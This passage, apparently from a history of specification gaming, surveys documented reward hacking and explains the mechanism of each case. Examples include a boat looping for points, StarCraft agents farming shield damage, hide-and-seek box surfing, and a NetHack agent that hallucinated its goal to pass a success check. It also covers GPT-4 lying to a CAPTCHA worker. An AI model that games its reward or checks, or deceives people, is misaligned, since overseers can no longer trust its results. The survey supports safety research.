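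Lehman and Stanley concluded that an objective can mislead a search, especially when it is ambitious, because the intermediate solutions that lead to a difficult goal often don't resemble it. They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged walker. Those evolved with novelty search traveled about 4.0 meters on average, against 2.9 meters for those evolved with a fitness function that rewarded distance. Novelty search rewards a walker for falling over in a new way, and some falls involve leg movements that later become steps. Sims had to prevent falling because his creatures evolved to fall and didn't progress beyond it.

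### The limits of novelty

The maze result depends partly on comparing novelty search with a poor fitness function, which measured distance to the exit through the walls. A function that measured distance along the corridors would have led robots straight to the exit. That distance is easy to calculate with a map of the maze, but Lehman and Stanley had in mind the many real problems for which nobody has an equivalent map.

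Novelty search also depends on which behaviors the designer chooses to compare. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, which is closely related to getting out of a maze. If they had compared the number of left turns, the search could have kept finding new behaviors without leaving the first dead end. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011), Kistemaker and Whiteson confirmed in experiments that this choice strongly affects how well the method works.

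Novelty search also works less well when there are many possible behaviors. Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall of their maze, so that robots could wander into unlimited open space where every stopping point was new. Novelty search then rarely solved the maze and did not do significantly better than the ordinary fitness function. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used a task with far more possible solutions than the mazes and found that selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for fitness. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search*, showed mathematically that in the long run the method samples the behavior space roughly uniformly, which works well in a small space but poorly in a vast one.

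Researchers have therefore mostly brought the goal back in some form. Cuccu and Gomez used novelty to keep a fitness-based search diverse. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates into categories of behavior and keeps the best scorer in each. A robot in an unusual corridor competes only with others in that corridor. But the scores still come from a fitness function, so a flaw in that function can produce an exploit in every category.

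### Curiosity and the noisy television

Reinforcement learning's version of this idea is the curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, in addition to any reward from the task. One common method trains a model to predict what the agent will see next and sets the bonus equal to the size of the prediction error. The bonus is large when the agent enters a new room and shrinks as the model learns to predict what the agent sees there.

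Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable. The standard example is a television that shows random noise. Suppose the model's error in a new corridor starts at 1 point and halves on every visit. The total bonus from the corridor can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. Now put a screen at the end of the corridor that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The model can do no better than predict gray (0.5), so its squared error is 0.25 every time. Eight flickers earn the agent as much as the corridor ever could, and each further flicker adds another 0.25, so an agent that maximizes this bonus will keep watching the screen.

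Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding prediction error around 1990, anticipated this problem. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he suggested rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. Predictions of random noise never improve, so noise brings no reward in the long run. But improvement is difficult to measure reliably, and many later systems went back to rewarding the error itself.

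Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to filter out the noise. They trained a network to infer, from two successive views, which action the agent had taken between them. This task required the network to represent only things that the agent's actions affected, and the agent earned its bonus for errors in predicting that representation. The representation would omit leaves moving in the wind, because the agent doesn't control them.

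In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent affect it through an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently given enough training.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), by several of the same researchers, proposed a different kind of prediction. A fixed neural network with random settings turns each view into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the same view. Its errors are large for unfamiliar views and small for familiar ones. The second network doesn't have to predict which channel comes next, so a television with a limited number of channels eventually produces only small errors, and the agent gets little reward for watching it.

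The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that earlier agents had often scored nothing. But once agents had collected all the rewards they knew how to get, they often stayed near dangerous objects, for example jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. Surviving beside a skull is difficult, so the agents had seen relatively few such moments and the bonus for them stayed high.

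### An agent that watched the flowers

A simpler bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. The agent might earn 1/√N on its Nth visit, which gives 1 point the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. This method needs a rule for when two states are the same. If every difference on the screen makes a new state, 20 small patches that flicker independently between two shades produce more than a million states.

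Peter Whidden had a similar problem in 2023 when he trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large world, catches creatures and trains them for battle. An agent pressing random buttons would take far too long to reach the game's first real reward, so Whidden's program recorded the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it for any screen that differed enough from all of them.

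The agent reached an area with animated flowers and water and stayed there. The animations kept producing pixel combinations that the program counted as new, so standing still earned more reward than exploring. Whidden raised the threshold so that a screen had to differ from earlier ones by several hundred pixels to count as new, and the agent moved on.

The threshold is a compromise. A new landscape changes most of the screen, but both a newly opened door and an animation may change only a few pixels. A later version of Whidden's program stopped comparing screens and instead rewarded reaching new map coordinates, which animations do not affect. But the agent then gets no curiosity bonus for finding something new in a place it has already visited, such as a character with new dialogue.

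Whidden also rewarded the agent for the combined levels of the creatures in its team, and this bonus failed in the opposite way from the bicycle's. In one game the agent put a creature into storage at a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. The combined level dropped sharply, the program subtracted the loss from the agent's reward, and from then on the agent avoided the centers, even though it needed them. Taking the creature out again would have restored the points, much as a potential-based bonus cancels out around a loop, but the agent never stayed long enough to learn that.

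Whidden's solution was to reward increases and ignore decreases. A careless version of this would bring back the bicycle's loop, since an agent could store a creature, take it out and be rewarded for the same levels repeatedly. The program can prevent that by recording the highest total so far and rewarding the agent only for exceeding it.

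## Game-playing agents that exploited scores and simulators, 2016 to 2024

Whidden had to write his own reward for Pokémon Red, but many games come with a score. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses a large neural network as the policy, often use that score as the reward. The score changes many times during a game, so it gives an agent far more to learn from than a single reward for winning. It is still a proxy for winning, because game designers award points to people who already want to win.

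### Points without progress

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, although most people would say that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each turn so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average. Like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, the boat could collect the same rewards each time it circled.

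OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, rather than adding a bonus for targets to a reward for finishing. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind (2020), describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy of an underlying reward, and here there was no underlying reward for finishing.

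Awarding points for each target only once would have removed this exploit. OpenAI suggested broader remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players, asking people to judge some of its races, or training it on many racing games so that it could infer that finishing matters. In its post, OpenAI did not report testing these on CoastRunners, and it warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong. For example, if most racing games penalize driving off the road only slightly, an agent might conclude that doing so doesn't matter in other settings either.

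Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but it didn't show in the scores. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, where a score 20% above human level would normally count as a success.

The jump in score was much bigger in the Atari game Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's color while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s, on this and seven other games. Their program adjusted the 1.7 million numbers that define a neural network. In each generation it made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, had each copy play a game, and used a weighted average of the best 50 to start the next generation.

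In one training run, the agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube in a way that looked random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the agent quickly collected close to a million points.

The trick worked only from some starting conditions, and 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score. The other eight must have ended near a million points for the run to average 263,242, so probably no single game scored close to the average.

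In another solution, the agent waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could keep repeating the move.

Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the blinking didn't look right and that he doubted the arcade version would do it (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report a fix. They were comparing algorithms by their scores on standard games, and they presented both tricks as evidence of what an old, simple method could discover.

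The Freiburg team left the points at full size, a choice they said encouraged such behavior. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip rewards, which limits how much a single large bonus can attract an agent. In another game, Alien, the team's agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for killing each new one. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out.

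### The NetHack Challenge

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must descend through the dungeon, find an amulet and carry it out, which players call ascending. Ascending is easy to check but extremely hard to do. A 2021 competition open to programs of any kind ranked entries first by how many times they ascended and then by their median score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

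Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that many teams sacrificed progress deeper into the dungeon for higher scores. Some programs kept to the top levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. Staying there probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food.

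As a side effect of using the median, entries gained nothing by playing on with a strong character once its score was safely above the middle. If three games score 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 points, the median is 5,000, and it stays at 5,000 even if the best game reaches 90,000. Some entries quit these high-scoring games early, which left more time for the others.

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents learned to stay on early levels, but in some cases a programmer probably chose to exploit the score this way. The top three entries overall consisted of hand-written rules. The best entry in the neural network category also seems to have stayed on the first level, but its network had learned only to fight, and hand-written rules controlled its exploration.

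The score usually reflects good play. Human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points, while the winning program's median was 5,300. But some experts try to ascend with as few points as possible, so even excellent play can produce a low score. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests give credit for specific achievements along the way. Those achievements would still be a proxy, but a program could not earn them just by killing weak monsters.

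### Two rewards and two exploits in StarCraft

Rewarding only victory does not always prevent these problems. Researchers tried both kinds of reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and agents found an exploit under each.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchmark in which each unit in one army has its own agent, which sees only what is near that unit. StarCraft's built-in AI, a set of hand-written rules, controls the other army. The agents win if they kill every enemy before time runs out. The standard reward gives points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. An alternative gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

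Some battles are against the Protoss, whose units have shields that absorb damage before the unit loses health. A shield recovers if the unit is not hit for a while. The standard reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover before attacking again.

Suppose, with invented values, that the last enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and the agents earn 1 point for each point of damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory. Killing it directly earns 360. Stripping its shield eight times, letting it recover in between, earns 400 without a kill. If later rewards count in full, the best plan is to repeat this cycle until time has almost run out and then win, so a larger bonus for victory would not stop the delay. Taking back the points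 whenever the shield recovered would stop it, because each cycle would then earn nothing. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched the exploit but don't say how.

The other exploit appeared in experiments without shaping. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that rewards were rising and everyone thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched some battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the benchmark's software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took back control of their units and fought for them.

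The new reward gave no points for damage, so the agents had no reason to let shields recover. It also correctly measured victory, the researchers' goal, but it did not require the agents to win the battle themselves. The team fixed this by changing the rules at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back when attacked, without an order. For the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues also switched off this built-in response in the agents' units to encourage the agents to find their own tactics.

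The sparse reward may have made the second exploit more likely. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone as prohibitively hard in most of these battles, because an untrained team hardly ever wins. To leave the area, a team only has to walk far enough in one direction, and a capable player then takes over the battle. This was probably the easiest way to win for a team that couldn't yet fight, and training then reinforced it.

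This comparison relies on researchers' recollections rather than a controlled experiment, and their accounts differ on which exploit came first. But the two mechanisms are clear enough to show why changing the reward did not fully solve the problem. Most researchers have kept the standard reward, which the benchmark's designers recommend for fair comparisons. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) instead rewarded agents only when every enemy was dead, to make exploration harder. It distinguishes this from earlier "sparse" versions that also rewarded individual deaths.

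### Hide-and-seek and a learned copy of Doom

A fault in the simulated world can persist however the reward is changed, as Sims found with his twitching swimmers. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2020, the reward was close to the rules of the children's game. Hiders earned it by staying hidden, and seekers by finding them. The hiders had a head start, and both teams could move and lock boxes, ramps and pieces of wall.

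In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going outside it.

After that, the agents played as the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked the entrances to their rooms with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Then the seekers discovered what the researchers called box surfing. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter.

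An agent could move a box while standing on it because the simulator let the agent apply a force directly to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. A person standing on a box has to push backward on it to move forward, so neither gets far. The simulated agent didn't have to push against anything, so it could carry the box along beneath it.

The hiders also found that they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues mention no repair for either trick. Letting agents push themselves only while standing on the floor would have stopped box surfing. Competition between the teams probably made such discoveries more likely, because each good strategy one team found gave the other a reason to keep searching.

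Programmers had written the physics of that world by hand. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a world that neural networks had learned from the video game Doom. One network compressed each image from the game into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the next list from the current one. Together they formed a rough copy of the game that could take less computation to run than the original. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller to play inside the copy, where monsters throw fireballs at the player.

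In the first experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller made it disappear by moving in certain ways, which the rules of the real game don't allow. The prediction network was reliable only in situations similar to those it had learned from, and unusual movements led to situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to seeing the memory of the game engine. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that produced useful errors.

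They warned that a policy like this looks good in the model and fails in the actual game. This failure is also harder to fix than box surfing, because a programmer can find and rewrite the rule that lets agents push themselves in midair, but a learned model has no separate rule for fireballs. The researchers could correct that error by training the model on more examples that include the strange movements, but other errors might remain. Testing the controller in the real game would reveal the failure, but frequent tests would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

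### Items that the agent never made

Other agents exploited the check for success. Researchers at OpenAI (Baker and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game about collecting materials and building things, with a simulated keyboard and mouse. A person needs about 10 minutes to get a diamond, and must first gather wood, make a crafting table, use the table to make a wooden pickaxe, and work up to better tools. Random play would almost never get that far, so the researchers first trained a network to imitate people in online videos and then improved it with reinforcement learning that included rewards for obtaining particular items.

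The program that gave out these rewards checked the player's inventory for the item. But if a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears there without the player making it or using any materials. The player can't use this item. The agent learned to collect rewards this way. It received credit for a crafting table but had no table on which to make a pickaxe, so it never reached the later rewards.

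The game did not count a phantom item as crafted, so rewarding actual crafting would probably have closed the loophole. Dharna and colleagues report that the problem instead disappeared when they started from a network that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, in which people repeatedly make tables and simple tools. They think this network could already craft well enough to reach the more valuable items. If it came across the glitch later, exploiting it would bring a quick reward but a lower total, because phantom tools are useless for mining.

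The flaw in the check remained, but a better player had less reason to exploit it, only because the later rewards required real tools. The CoastRunners score included no comparable rewards, so a better driver might only have circled more efficiently.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The most elaborate exploit of a success check comes from NetHack, where one standard task gives an agent 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. No method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) combined the task's reward with a second one from a language model.

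NetHack often displays short messages about what just happened, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed the language model Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of game moments and asked which message in each pair suggested better play. They then trained a reward function to reproduce Llama 2's preferences. A separate agent played the game and received frequent rewards from this function for things like opening doors and killing monsters.

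With both rewards, the agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues later gave the figure as 40%). The researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level.

The agent stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While a NetHack character is hallucinating, every monster looks like some other creature, and the appearance keeps changing. The agent then found a monster and stood near it without attacking. If the agent survived long enough, the monster might at some point look like the Oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it marked the task complete.

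The agent had to avoid fighting the monster, because a dead monster can't change its appearance. If, for illustration, the game picked one of 400 appearances at random every turn, an agent that spent 100 turns near a monster would have a chance of 1 − (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 22%, of seeing the Oracle at least once.

An agent trained only on the task's own reward never found this trick. It would have had to survive, find the right monster, eat it and then behave peacefully, all before receiving any reward. The language model's reward helped agents learn some of these skills, and agents trained on that reward alone lived longer and fought better. The reward may also have helped more directly, since the messages it scored highest included offers to eat a corpse.

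Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behavior alone can produce bad behavior together. D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, also calls it wireheading, which means getting reward by manipulating the signal instead of achieving the goal.

The task had always given the same reward for a hallucinated Oracle as for a real one. Agents trained on that reward alone looked harmless because they weren't good enough to earn it either way. Their failure to find the exploit was therefore weak evidence that the check was sound, and a stronger learner exposed the flaw.

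The researchers also tested a corrected version of the task, in which success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent still did well, though it succeeded less often. In a separate experiment, they kept the faulty check but slightly reworded the instructions to the language model. This changed the model's preferences, and therefore the second reward, and the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the Oracle instead. The researchers might never have noticed that the agent could exploit the check if they had tried only that wording.

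## How the cases were collected, retold and used as evidence, 2002 to 2026

Klissarov and colleagues described the hallucinated Oracle in their paper and based an argument on it. In earlier decades, researchers who came across an exploit usually fixed the bug and published only the run that worked. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists think surprise, as a personal experience, has no place in a paper. The exploit seldom had much to do with the researchers' question and often got in the way of answering it. Papers also usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and reviewers often punish authors who break this convention.

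Researchers passed the stories on by word of mouth, in their own groups and at conferences, and used them as comic relief in talks. The evolved radio was an exception. Bird and Layzell published it because it supported their argument about how new senses arise, so readers can check later accounts against the original.

### The radio retold

The first retellings mostly drew on Graham-Rowe's 2002 magazine report and treated the radio as a curiosity. The blog Boing Boing wrote that the experiment had "spontaneously invented the radio" and repeated a remark that nobody knew how the circuit had "figured out" its antenna. ScienceBlog's *Sine o' the times* described a "mischievous group of transistors". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in nanotechnology and other future technologies, posted a reader's summary, *automated engineering reinvents radio*, in which the program produces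 a radio instead of an oscillator "as it was told to do". These phrases suggest a disobedient inventor, but the program had only kept and varied the circuits that scored well.

The radio story entered the debate about the dangers of AI through *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* calls his mention of the radio a passing reference. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Nick Bostrom*, he concluded from such cases that a superintelligence would be difficult to isolate reliably, because programs had already found hardware solutions that looked unworkable but functioned.

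Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) wrongly credits the experiment to a team from Duke University, probably because a copy of Bird and Layzell's paper is on a Duke website. Bird was at the University of Sussex, and Layzell had moved to Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol.

The radio also has its own entry in *AI Finds A Way*, the collection that Dharna and colleagues released in August 2026. The entry is based entirely on the 2002 paper but differs from it in several ways.

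| Point | Results in the 2002 paper | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Where the researchers worked | University of Sussex and Hewlett-Packard | Duke University (Hackaday) |
| What served as the aerial | Tracks on the evolvable motherboard itself | Part of a nearby circuit board (ScienceBlog) |
| How many circuits received signals | "Some of the circuits" | One (Graham-Rowe, Salon, Dharna and colleagues) |
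| Their scores | "High fitness" | "Near-perfect" (Dharna and colleagues) |
| Their output | Weak, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency | A functioning solution (*Nick Bostrom*, on such cases in general) |
| Successful oscillators | 10 of 20 runs | A few circuits (Salon); no mention (Graham-Rowe, Dharna and colleagues) |
| Why there were no capacitors | Large ones are hard to build into a chip | To force a non-obvious solution (Dharna and colleagues) |

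Three of these simplifications began in the paper's abstract, and a writer who relied on it would have repeated them. Unlike the results section, the abstract describes a single network of transistors, states without qualification that it used radio waves from nearby PCs, and leaves out the ten successful oscillators.

The missing oscillators matter most, because without them a reader would assume that Layzell's fitness function had simply failed, when half of the runs produced what he wanted. The phrase "near-perfect" is a smaller problem. The paper doesn't give the receivers' scores, and the formula had no fixed perfect score because it kept adding points for a stronger output.

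Dharna and colleagues also quote the paper in a way that changes what one sentence refers to. Bird and Layzell wrote that "these results" show that unconstrained evolution on hardware can exploit any physical property that affects a circuit. In the paper, that sentence follows the oscilloscope and soldering iron cases and covers them as well as the radio. The 2026 quotation joins it directly to the passage on radio signals, so the general conclusion seems to rest on one case, and the evidence for it looks weaker than it was.

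### From a new sense to a warning

Bird and Layzell called this kind of evolution a potentially powerful approach to designing robot sensors, although they noted that its circuits don't always work in other surroundings. In their later article, Bird and colleagues used Peter Cariani's ranking of adaptive robots, which puts devices that can build their own sensors at the top.

The first warnings appeared in accounts of Thompson's circuit. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is mostly enthusiastic about evolved hardware, but near the end it considers the risks of using such circuits in medical equipment and flight controls. It suggests that a dormant "gene" might become active without notice, or that poorly defined criteria might lead a system to try something dangerous. This is a worry about unreliable products, and Thompson had already raised a version of it when he proposed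 testing candidates on many chips.

Bostrom worried about containment. How We Get To Next then recommended the radio as a case study for explaining the issues to people outside AI. By 2026 Dharna and colleagues were calling the circuit's behavior cheating. They concluded that anything that can influence an optimizer's objective, including people, can become part of its environment. They called for "great care and constant vigilance" in deploying learning systems.

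The hopeful and worried readings both rely on the fact that a search can use physical effects its designers didn't consider. Someone who wants new sensors can welcome this, but someone who has to keep a system isolated must expect connections that nobody has listed. The experiment doesn't fully support the second conclusion. The receivers picked up signals but didn't send messages, and nobody had tried to isolate them, since a PC loaded and scored every circuit. The search could also rewire the hardware directly. The radio is therefore good evidence that designers overlook physical channels, but much weaker evidence that a program confined to an ordinary computer would find one and use it to communicate.

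### How researchers gathered the stories

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic wanted to record the stories while the people involved could still tell them. They sent a call to their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper, which first appeared in 2018 and was formally published in 2020. The paper does not include the evolved radio, and Thompson's circuit appears only as a comparison in someone else's anecdote. Thompson was not a co-author.

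"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" aims mainly to convince biologists and others that evolution inside a computer is as inventive as natural evolution. AI safety is not its main purpose. The paper argues that arguments from oral tradition "lack teeth", and it arranges its anecdotes under 27 headings. Eleven concern badly specified fitness functions or exposed bugs, and the other 16 concern solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled something in biology. Peter Bentley, for example, evolved designs for tables after professional designers told him that a computer couldn't invent one, and a table built from one of them stayed in use for nearly two decades.

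Some readers treated the collection as comedy. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* picked out the robots that wiggled up walls. But Lehman and colleagues had also pointed out that their examples were relevant to AI safety. According to Dharna and colleagues' later call for anecdotes, AI safety publications cited the paper and a course at the University of California, Berkeley, put it on its syllabus.

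Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started a public list within weeks of the paper's release. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) combined examples from several existing lists and invited readers to send more through a form. She asked for behavior that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The list gives an example's original source and, separately, where Krakovna found it. The entry for Feldt's aircraft brake, for instance, cites his 1998 article and credits Lehman and colleagues. According to a comment under the Alignment Forum copy of the post, the attention brought in a number of new submissions.

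By April 2020, when Krakovna and her colleagues wrote their article for Google DeepMind, the list had about 60 examples. The article introduced the idea with King Midas, whose touch turned even his food to gold, and with a student who copies homework to get the right answers. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from a Georgetown University research center, also uses real-world examples to explain specification problems. It argues that these problems will matter more as machine learning spreads to higher-stakes settings.

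Dharna and colleagues extended the approach to all of AI. Their collection of 26 anecdotes represents more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from already public papers, interviews and posts. They advertised for stories on social media and wrote to people who had told them a good one before, for example "over drinks at a conference".

The people collecting these cases mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would deceive or threaten someone, and looked for surprises that turned up during other work. This makes the stories more convincing in one respect, because the researchers doing that work had no reason to steer the system toward an exploit.

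The collections aren't independent. Lehman and Clune organized the first and co-wrote the 2026 one, and Krakovna worked on the list, the DeepMind article and the 2026 collection. Many examples appear in more than one place, so adding 32, 60 and 26 would count some cases two or three times.

### The tank that may never have been photographed

The usual cautionary tale about neural networks is older than any of these collections. In a common version, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks in photographs. It did very well, even on photographs not used in training, but failed in the field. The pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and the pictures without them from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

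The writer Gwern Branwen looked for the source of the tank story and followed it through decades of books, lectures and articles, back to the 1960s. The versions disagree about the weather, whose tanks they were and how the mistake was discovered. He found no first-hand account and no published experiment that matched the story, and concluded that it was probably an urban legend.

Something like the tank story could still have happened, because networks do learn shortcuts of this kind, as Ellefsen's did with the order of food and poison. But that experiment can't confirm the tank story. The story's plausible moral probably helped it survive, since people who knew the general problem was real had little reason to ask for a source.

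Branwen's page also offers documented alternatives to the tank story. A copy of Krakovna's post on Longterm Wiki shows that its opening words link to that part of the page. The tank story, which Branwen couldn't verify, therefore indirectly helped to start a list of better examples.

Other stories are more trustworthy than the tank story but less trustworthy than the evolved radio. For example, the story of the soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball rests on a personal communication to a named researcher, which is weaker evidence than a paper describing the exploit.

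Repetition can make a detail look well supported even when every copy comes from one mistaken source. Damn Interesting says that Thompson's circuit used 37 cells, that five of them had no connection to the rest, and that the circuit failed if any one of the five was disabled. The correct total is 32. Davidson had also overcounted by five in 1997, so Damn Interesting probably took the number from him or from someone who had read him. The article also says that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how the circuit worked, although Thompson and Layzell had published their analysis eight years earlier.

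### What first-hand accounts can fix

The compilers knew about this problem. Lehman and colleagues describe their paper as a fact-checked collection of first-hand accounts, and its co-authors include Sims, Krcah, Feldt, Ofria and others who ran the experiments. Dharna and colleagues used block quotations to separate the researchers' words from their own, listed the source of every anecdote, and sometimes asked the researchers behind public accounts for more detail. Their call promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final publication.

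First-hand accounts are a good answer to the worry that the stories are invented. A named researcher describing her own program, usually with a paper or a video to go with it, is a more reliable source than someone repeating a secondhand story about tanks.

Checking also corrected at least one famous exaggeration. In 2023, news reports said that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model did choose to lie to the worker, saying that it had a vision impairment. But Dharna and colleagues found in the evaluators' report that researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and carried out the model's instructions by hand.

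First-hand checking is less reliable for details. Chrabaszcz and Hutter, who ran the Q\*bert experiment, are among the co-authors of the 2018 collection. According to the collection, the game for some reason didn't count the agent's jump off the pyramid as a lost life. According to their own paper, the agent lost a life and earned another with its points. The first version implies a bug in the game, and the second implies a generous scoring rule.

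Some errors may be lapses of memory, since several contributors were describing work from 20 years earlier. Others come from condensing a technical result into a page. The original paper is the better source when it describes the exploit, but many of these stories have no such paper.

### Existence and frequency

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved walking styles for a simulated six-legged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk with all six feet off the ground, but evolution produced a style in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

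A second case, with a different robot and algorithm, shows that the first wasn't peculiar to one program. Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with reinforcement learning and removed the rule that ended a trial when the humanoid fell. It dropped to the ground at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. Both teams had treated foot contact as a necessary part of walking.

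Explaining the mechanism behind a case is often more useful than retelling the story. For example, a researcher who knows why Ellefsen's networks succeeded can check whether another experiment presents its examples in a fixed order. Lehman and colleagues draw practical advice from their cases, such as watching simulated solutions regularly and examining one's own design as an adversary would.

The collections can't show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues write that the number and diversity of their examples suggest that surprise is common, and the DeepMind article calls specification gaming common before giving its total of about 60 examples. Neither source reports how many experiments produced no such result.

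Suppose 50 researchers each send in one exploit. If those are all the exploits in 100,000 experiments, the rate is 0.05%. If researchers ran 10,000 experiments and reported one exploit in 20, there were 1,000 exploits and the rate is 10%. The editors would receive the same 50 stories in both cases, although the second rate is 200 times the first.

Researchers forget exploits, don't bother to report them or never notice them, which makes the problem of unintended solutions look smaller. But it also looks larger and more dramatic because editors choose the most striking stories. The 32 published anecdotes are about a third of the 90 submissions, but that fraction reflects the editors' taste and the space they had.

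In their call for anecdotes, Dharna and colleagues asked for surprising behavior "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Twelve of their 26 anecdotes are about gaming the training signal or breaking the environment's constraints, and another six, most of them also failures, involve large pretrained models. Together these make up 18 of the 26, compared with 11 of 27 headings in the earlier collection. The increase could reflect a change in AI, but a change in what the editors asked for would also produce it.

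Lehman and colleagues proposed a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised. It would help show how common exploits are, but only partly, because it would count surprises rather than exploits. A researcher who, unlike Krcah, never watches the evolved creatures could miss an exploit and so have no surprise to report.

Hindsight also tends to make events seem more predictable than they were, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this before judging the experimenters. Layzell had guarded against mains hum, the obvious signal from outside the circuit, but his fitness function now looks careless because it rewarded other outside signals. Showing that researchers could have foreseen an exploit would require predictions written down before the run, and the anecdotes seldom include any.

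Some individual experiments do have a known total from which to calculate a rate, such as the Q\*bert agent's 30 test games or the program repairs that Qi and colleagues re-examined. But each rate applies only to one kind of search with one way of scoring, and a different fitness function or a stronger algorithm could produce a very different one.

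## Theory and experiments on when a proxy objective fails, 2018 to 2026

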